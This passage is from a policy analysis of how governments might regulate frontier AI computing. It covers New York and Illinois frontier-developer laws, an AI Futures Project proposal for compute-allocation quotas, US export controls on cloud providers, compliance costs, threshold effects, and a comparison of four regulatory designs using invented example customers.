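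The first version of New York's law came closer to measuring research. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered some models trained on the outputs of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the switch to the revenue test and a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The change gave companies operating in both states a consistent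 definition, but it removed the spending test, under which a laboratory with no sales could still be covered.

The official text from the New York State Senate also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on those that haven't, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

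The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) described the audit requirement as the only one of its kind in American AI law. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license auditors for large frontier developers.

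The 10²⁶ threshold will cover more developers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In making its recommendation, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

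### Dividing up a company's computing

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposals would regulate how each frontier company divides its computing. This is a kind of zoning inside the company, and it would apply wherever the chips were.

In the main version, a company would use at least 70 percent of its computing to run models for outside customers. At least 25 percent would go to safety research that it published, or to outside nonprofits working on AI safety. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving its own models.

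The hypothetical frontier developer would have 70,000 chips for customers, 25,000 for safety and 5,000 for everything else. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over two years on those 5,000 chips, compared with 39 days on all 100,000.

The quota would protect commercial service because a company couldn't take chips away from customers to speed up its research. The company could keep earning money from most of its hardware, and customers could keep using existing models. Nearly all of the restriction would fall on the company's own researchers, though customers would wait longer for better models.

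A percentage quota also rewards growth. To keep all 100,000 chips for its own research, the developer would need 2 million in total and enough customers for 1.4 million of them. Expanding this way might make AI services cheaper, but it would weaken the slowdown that the quota is supposed to achieve. A laboratory with no product would have to find customers quickly or leave most of its chips idle.

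The proposal is meant for frontier companies but doesn't define them. The chatbot firm trains nothing and would easily meet the 70 percent minimum, but if the safety quota applied to it too, it would have to give up a quarter of its chips, worth about $12 million a week in rent. A definition like the ones in the state laws would exclude the firm.

It is also unclear where computing rented to other companies would fit. Some frontier developers run public clouds, and a customer that fine-tunes a model there isn't buying inference. If only inference counted toward the 70 percent, that customer would compete with the developer's researchers for the last 5 percent. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting any computing sold to an independent customer for its own work.

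### Checking the shares

The AI Futures Project proposes giving government or independent auditors roughly the access of a trusted employee. The auditors would compare the company's claims with its internal records and check that work it attributed to customers was really for them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. If the penalties for cheating were harsh, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough.

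However, work for customers can also help train the next model. A developer could arrange for another company to generate training examples with the developer's chatbot, then buy them. The computing would count as serving customers even though it produced training data. The developer could also train on ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from serving customers. A bank that sends confidential documents to a chatbot might welcome that promise, but the developer would probably lose a useful way to find and fix the chatbot's mistakes.

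The safety quota has a different weakness, because research that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could separate the two, so it relies on companies publishing the research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and then share the results with its competitors.

Publication also makes some safety research harder, because a company may not want to run experiments on its newest system if it has to publish the code. The proposal would let companies withhold approved parts, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, while auditors could see everything. The quota would start at around 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the arrangement worked. At the starting level, little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

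### Other ways of slowing development

The simplest option is to set the customer quota at 100 percent. Companies could then serve existing models but not train better ones. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation. Even then, companies could stockpile data for later, and people could find ways to run models more efficiently.

Instead of setting the quotas, regulators could let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Customers would often get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research. Auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research and watch for developers that gave the work to an outside contractor with access to the newest model. If the limit applied to every customer, the provider might have to examine what each one was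 doing, and regulating the company would lose much of its privacy advantage.

In the long term, the AI Futures Project prefers to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1 percent a month. This would reward safer methods as well as slower ones. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A quota is cruder, but it applies equally to every company and violations are easier to prove. It also gives customers more certainty, because they can't work out from a risk limit how much service will remain available.

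The group would start strict limits around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all favor trying a moderate version.

### Developers the regulator doesn't know about

A law that regulates companies works best when the regulator knows which companies to watch. A new laboratory could rent 100,000 H100s and train a frontier model without telling the regulator. It would break the law if it hid a reportable incident, but the regulator might not know the laboratory existed. Its cloud provider, though, would know the size of the contract before training began.

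A narrow infrastructure rule could fill this gap. At 30 percent utilization, a customer needs about 10,600 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. Providers could report customers that rent at least that many, and the regulator could compare the names with a list such as New York's. The insurer and the start-up would be far below the reporting threshold, but the chatbot firm would be above it and have to explain that it doesn't train models.

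Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws cover any developer whose model is accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based. That includes nearly every major developer, but a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. New York's law also doesn't apply to a model that nobody develops, deploys or operates in New York, so a Chinese laboratory that trains in Malaysia and sells only in China could ignore it.

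The November 2026 rule can affect that laboratory because the laboratory depends on American chips and on a provider that wants to keep buying them. Company regulation offers no similar way to affect it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies should be enough for domestic rules, but that an international agreement would need hardware-based checks such as the network taps described earlier. It estimates that if American companies stopped improving their models, China would take about a year to catch up, so a purely domestic slowdown couldn't last much longer than that.

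### Splitting up a company

A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such divisions. Banking rules test whether companies are under common control, and labor law can treat related businesses as a single employer. An artificial split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

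The state laws prevent the simplest version by adding up the revenue of affiliates, but training may leave a gap. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and another continues for 6 × 10²⁵ more. The finished model is above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but neither subsidiary has used that many itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover the two together. California's definitions have no such clause, so its regulators might have to rely on more general law.

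Infrastructure rules based on ownership have the same weakness. Rules that count chips avoid part of it, because a cluster is the same size whoever rents it, but they don't help if a developer splits its work among several clouds.

Quotas give companies another reason to hide computing. If the frontier developer secretly rented 10,000 extra chips through an affiliate, it would triple the capacity available for its own research while its internal records still showed a research share of 5 percent. Auditors inside the company might miss the rental, but they would find it in the provider's bills if they knew which provider to ask.

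### What ordinary cloud customers notice

Regulating the company places the lightest direct burden on cloud customers. The insurer, the start-up and the chatbot firm need no permission, and their providers don't have to ask what they compute. Nor do providers have to ask who owns them, as they must under the November 2026 rule. Adding a check on only the very largest renters would still leave most customers unaffected.

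For a known developer with its own data centers, much of an infrastructure rule would duplicate the rules on the company. If the developer has filed its disclosure statement, published its safety framework and hired an auditor, a further report that it owns a large cluster adds little. A security standard for the building could still add something, because the state laws require large developers to describe how they protect their models' weights but don't set a minimum level of protection that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

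## What zoning costs commercial users

State laws for frontier developers don't affect most cloud customers, but a scheme that sorts chips, sites or renters usually burdens some firms it wasn't aimed at. The size of that burden is hard to estimate because the American rule on rented computing is only weeks old and most commenters on such rules have a stake in the answer.

### Who has estimated the costs

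American agencies must estimate how long their paperwork takes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) estimates 29.7 minutes for the bureau's standard application form, or about $74 for a compliance officer who costs $150 an hour. But the bureau uses the same estimate for every kind of export. A data center applying for a license under the November 2026 rule must first measure the computing it provides to covered companies and trace who owns its customers, which could take weeks. Agencies also benefit from low estimates when they want to issue a rule.

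Law firms describe a much heavier burden. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the new control to be "onerous" to apply, and Holland & Knight see a "significant new compliance burden" on companies from chip designers to cloud providers. Both firms have read the text closely, so their accounts are good evidence of what the duties are. They are weak evidence of the cost, because neither firm estimates it and both sell compliance advice, so they gain if clients are worried.

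Industry groups represent the companies that would have to pay for compliance. The i2Coalition, for example, represents firms that would have had to run the checks in the 2024 customer-identification proposal, and it complained that the proposal's scope was vague. Cloud providers can still comment on the November 2026 rule. Small customers rarely have the staff to write comments, so their costs may never appear in the record.

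The best measurements of how rules affect firms come from other fields, where economists have compared thousands of firms before and after a rule took effect, or above and below a threshold. Those studies show which side effects to expect from an AI rule, but not how much it would cost.

### A presumption that covers ordinary chips

Chip makers have given the most specific examples of a rule that restricts more than it targets. In January 2025, BIS tightened the rules for foundries, which make chips for other companies, because it feared that some customers were disguising AI chips as ordinary ones. Foundries had to presume that any logic chip made with 16-nanometer or finer technology was a controlled AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption was for an approved designer or packaging company to attest that the chip fell outside the limits.

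The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS for several exemptions. Designers often share a wafer to test prototypes, with only a few hundred chips of each design in a batch. The association argued that such batches can't support AI applications, and that the rule imposed a "substantial regulatory burden" on each one. It also wanted to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since the rule mainly targeted chips with more than 30 billion and very fast memory. Another request concerned "dummy" transistors, which calculate nothing and only help the factory produce an even surface. If a foundry has to count them, they could push an ordinary chip over the limit.

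The association's members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, and the industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad, so they have an interest in lighter controls. Still, the requests are credible because BIS can check them. A few hundred prototypes, for example, can't fill a large AI cluster. The association's claim that American controls are pushing customers toward foreign chip makers deserves less weight because it comes without sales figures.

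The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging companies now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if BIS hasn't approved or authorized the designer. Designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. An Israeli start-up with a chip for hospital scanners could lose months because BIS is worried about Chinese designers using false names.

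### Fixed costs and small providers

The November 2026 rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review, and providers of any size have to understand it. Suppose a basic compliance program costs $500,000 a year for a lawyer, software and record keeping. A provider that rents out 200 H100s at the 2024 price takes in about $9.8 million a year, so the program would cost it 5 percent of its revenue. A provider with 100,000 H100s takes in about $4.9 billion, so even a program that cost ten times as much would take only 0.1 percent of its revenue.

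The small provider can raise its prices, accept a lower profit or stop serving the customers who make the program necessary. Each choice helps its larger competitors. In the five countries with a location rule, American-owned providers also benefit from an exemption from individual licenses.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed about 27,000 websites when the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Cloud customers can't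 replace a provider as quickly as a website can remove a tracking tool, so a similar shift under zoning might start more slowly and be harder to reverse.

### Waiting for a license

An executive order of 1995 gives agencies 90 days to decide an export license application or refer it to the president, although several kinds of delay don't count toward the limit. Under the November 2026 rule, a customer with no Chinese ties may have to wait too. The Japanese provider in the earlier example rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory and then ordered 500 for a Japanese bank. If the license for the bank's chips took 90 days, the provider would lose about $6 million in rent at the 2024 price. It would avoid some expenses in the meantime, but the bank would go without its chips for three months.

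A duty to report causes much less delay, because the provider can file the report and carry on. BIS already accepts reporting for commercial recommender systems. It could do the same for other low-risk customers, though it would then have to deal with false reports after the fact.

### Who sees the answers

Chip sellers must keep records of a data center's ownership checks, according to National Law Review, so information about a customer's owners may pass from its cloud provider to a chip seller and then to BIS. The insurer might not mind telling its provider who owns it, but the start-up could have more to lose if a hardware dealer learns the name of a new investor during negotiations.

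A provider could limit this by giving the seller a signed summary of how many covered customers it has and how much computing they use, without naming them. But BIS requires "sufficient information", and a nervous seller may take that to mean the full customer list. BIS could easily resolve this by publishing a standard form.

### Contracts under uncertain rules

A three-year contract for 1,000 H100s is worth about $147 million at the 2024 rent, and both sides need to know whether it will stay legal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to identify the contracts that the new rule affects and estimate how much revenue they could lose if service stops. A provider that is unsure who owns a customer may insist on a right to cancel at short notice. The customer then has to plan around a service that could end within weeks.

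The Bureau of Industry and Security's treatment of affiliates shows how long such uncertainty can last. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension by two months, until January 10, 2027. A firm half-owned by a listed company can therefore buy some American goods without a license now, but it doesn't know whether it still can on January 11. A supplier may well prefer to sell to a competitor whose status is certain.

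### Capacity that moves to another country

When developers built data centers in Southeast Asia for Chinese renters, most of the companies that moved were ones the controls were meant to restrict. The new location rule for five countries, including Brazil, could also cause ordinary business to move.

BIS will review license applications for these countries case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS. A Brazilian insurer can document its own business thoroughly but cannot change Brazilian customs enforcement. An investor choosing between São Paulo and Lisbon might pick Lisbon to avoid this review, and Brazilian customers would then have to use more distant machines or pay more for local ones.

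### Refusing lawful customers to be safe

A provider that makes a mistake risks much more than it earns from a small customer. An advisory on Mondaq (2026), which predates the November rule, puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government can impose it for most violations without proving intent. It can also take away a company's export privileges, which could cut off a data center's supply of chips. According to the advisory, even operators that only house their tenants' machines may be liable.

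The new control on data centers does depend on knowledge, but BIS's presumption of knowledge weakens that protection. A provider might therefore still turn away a harmless customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese-owned accounting firm wants to rent one server with eight H100s for about $392,000 a year. The provider would make a profit of $78,000 before spending $20,000 on checks, leaving $58,000.

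If the only danger were a $370,000 penalty, the provider should accept the firm unless the chance of a violation was above 16 percent. But if a violation would also cost the provider $50 million in lost chip supply, a chance of about 0.1 percent would be enough to justify refusal. More checks would reduce the risk, but they would soon cost more than the customer is worth.

Banks have faced the same incentives under anti-money-laundering rules. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) and estimated that between 2014 and 2016 about 80 percent closed accounts for reasons related to those rules. Some of the closures were surely justified, and the survey doesn't show how many of the customers were innocent. There seems to be no similar survey of cloud providers yet, so the case that they will refuse lawful customers rests on their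 incentives and the experience of banks.

A government could change the incentives by protecting from liability any provider that had carried out a published list of checks, even if the customer had lied. A careless provider would remain liable. The checks would have to be strict enough that a customer couldn't pass them with a shell company and a plausible address.

### Stopping just below the threshold

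A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay small. Suppose a provider makes a yearly profit of $10,000 on each H100 it rents to companies covered by the November 2026 rule. It needs no license at 757 chips, but if it rents out one more, licensing and the related checks cost it $1 million a year. The table compares this with a gradual duty that costs $2,000 for each chip above 757. The costs and profits are invented.

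| H100s rented to covered companies | Profit before duties | Profit with a sharp threshold | Profit with a gradual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | $7.57 million | $7.57 million | $7.57 million |
| 758 | $7.58 million | $6.58 million | $7.58 million |
| 850 | $8.50 million | $7.50 million | $8.31 million |
| 1,257 | $12.57 million | $11.57 million | $11.57 million |

Under the sharp threshold, a provider with customers for 850 chips makes more money if it stops at 757 and turns away the rest. It would need 857 chips to make as much as it does at 757. Under the gradual duty, every additional chip increases its profit, so it has no reason to turn customers away. Providers with more than 1,257 chips pay more than they would under the sharp threshold, which seems reasonable if large clusters cause more concern.

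French firms have behaved this way in response to labor law. A company with 50 employees had to set up a works council and share its profits with staff, among other duties that smaller companies didn't have. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The drop at 50 is less sharp in payroll records, so some of those firms had probably underreported their size instead of staying small. In 2019 France softened many such thresholds by applying the duties only after a company had exceeded the limit for five years in a row.

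Cloud providers may respond even more strongly than French employers, because a provider can decline a rental more easily than a factory can do without a worker. Some companies will also stay below a threshold to evade the rule. BIS used to tell foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and very fast memory. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, BIS lowered the transistor limit partly because a customer could order a chip just under it and have a packaging company build the chip into a more powerful product. A regulator that sees 757 rented chips can't tell from the number alone whether the provider is cautious or hiding something.

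A license is harder to adjust by degrees than a fee, since BIS either grants it or doesn't, but the duties before it can increase in steps. A provider might send a one-page notice at 400 H100s, check ownership at 758 and need a license only at 3,000. If these steps cost $50,000, $150,000 and $800,000 a year, the provider would need 5, 15 and 80 more chips to cover them. At 3,000 chips, adding 80 is growth of under 3 percent, while the single threshold at 758 requires 13 percent. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sets separate thresholds for declarations and inspections. One disadvantage is that the lowest step covers companies that previously had no duties, so it has to be very cheap.

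### The four customers under four designs

The table applies the four tests to the four invented customers. All four rent computing in Japan from a provider that also serves some Chinese companies, and none has an owner or customer in a listed country. The license follows the November 2026 rule. The opt-in zone requires strong security and accepts only sites above 100 megawatts, which rules out every customer except the frontier developer. The inference-only sites run approved models, and training takes place at licensed sites. The company rule resembles California's law, and the frontier developer has enough revenue to count as large.

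| Design | Customer | Forbidden? | Permission needed? | Cost, delay or disclosure | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-and-ownership license | Insurer | No | No | States who owns it | Another tenant may delay new chips |
| Size-and-ownership license | Start-up | No | No | States who owns it | Another tenant may delay new chips |
| Size-and-ownership license | Chatbot firm | No | No | Also states whether it serves Chinese companies | Another tenant may delay new chips |
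| Size-and-ownership license | Frontier developer | No | No | Also states whether it serves Chinese companies | Another tenant may delay new chips |
| Opt-in zone | Insurer | No | No | None | Slightly higher prices |
| Opt-in zone | Start-up | No | No | None | Slightly higher prices |
| Opt-in zone | Chatbot firm | No | No | None | Longer wait for power equipment |
| Opt-in zone | Frontier developer | No | Only to enter | High security costs if it enters | Falls behind rivals if it stays out |
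| Inference-only sites | Insurer | No | For a new version of its model | Inspections and interruptions | Higher prices |
| Inference-only sites | Start-up | Can't fine-tune there | For its fine-tuned model | Moves work between two sites | Fewer places to train |
| Inference-only sites | Chatbot firm | No | For a new model | Inspections and spare capacity | Can't rent idle hours for training |
| Inference-only sites | Frontier developer | Can't train there | To train elsewhere | Heavy inspections | Fewer places to train |
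| Company rule | Insurer | No | No | None | Little |
| Company rule | Start-up | No | No | Perhaps some legal advice | Little |
| Company rule | Chatbot firm | No | No | None | Little |
| Company rule | Frontier developer | No | No | Publishes safety plans and reports incidents | Little |

The license burdens the frontier developer little more than the insurer. BIS wrote the rule to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so a frontier developer from any other country mostly has to answer questions. A government that used the same design to prevent dangerous training would slightly burden many small firms while barely restricting frontier developers, its main target.

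The opt-in zone places little burden on the insurer and the start-up, but companies outside it have no say in any priority orders that delay their equipment. Inference-only sites place the heaviest burden on customers who never train a large model. The company rule scores best for all three customers, though the table measures only the burden of each design, not how well it would find a developer who was hiding.

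### The same start-up with a Chinese parent

If a company in Shanghai owned the start-up, the provider would need a license to supply the 1,000 H100s, because their aggregate TPP of 15.8 million is above the American threshold of 12 million. The provider would need the license even though the start-up would still be fine-tuning the same open model for the same three weeks.

The start-up could avoid the license by renting only 757 chips. The job would then take just under 28 days instead of 21, but it would use the same number of chip-hours, so the rent would still be about $2.8 million. A week's delay is better than waiting up to 90 days for a decision, and BIS would gain almost nothing, because the finished model would be identical.

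That works only if the provider has no other covered customers or counts each customer's chips separately. If a Chinese bank already rented 300 of its chips and the provider counted both customers' chips together, the start-up could rent 457, and the job would take 46 days. The start-up could also rent all 1,000 chips in Virginia, where the rule doesn't apply. These choices make sense for the start-up and its provider, but none depends on whether the fine-tuned model is dangerous.

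Having a Chinese parent wouldn't change the start-up's results under the other three designs, at least as the table describes them. An inspector at an inference-only site would ask for approval of the new model no matter who owned the company. The zone's minimum size would still exclude the start-up, and the company rule would still depend on how much computing the start-up used for training.

### What commerce gains

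These burdens have to be compared with those of whatever the government would do without zoning, which may be to restrict computing in some other way. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed several bills to tighten or codify chip controls, with overwhelming support, according to the advisory on Mondaq. If the likely alternative to zoning is a license requirement for every large buyer, zoning is much easier for most customers, including the Polish bank in the earlier example, because they only have to answer one question about ownership.

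Clear exemptions also have commercial value. For a year and a half, data center operators didn't know what would replace the Diffusion Rule. An operator in Germany with no covered customers can now finance a building with more confidence. The benefit is smaller for operators near a boundary, and BIS's claims about its 2023 control have reduced it.

Security duties can open a market as well as burden it. In May 2025, the United States made agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that allowed large exports of advanced chips. U.S. officials had worried for years about security in the region, and the agreements imposed strict security and reporting requirements on a select group of users. By accepting these requirements, those users got chips they might otherwise have gone without. Customers also benefit if better security makes their provider harder to steal from, though few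 would pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service.

Categories can also let a government relax a blanket control. BIS did this in January 2026 when it eased its review of some chip exports to China. If its rules had not separated those chips from the best ones, it could hardly have eased review for one group without easing it for the other. But the decision was political, and a later administration could use the same categories to tighten the controls again.
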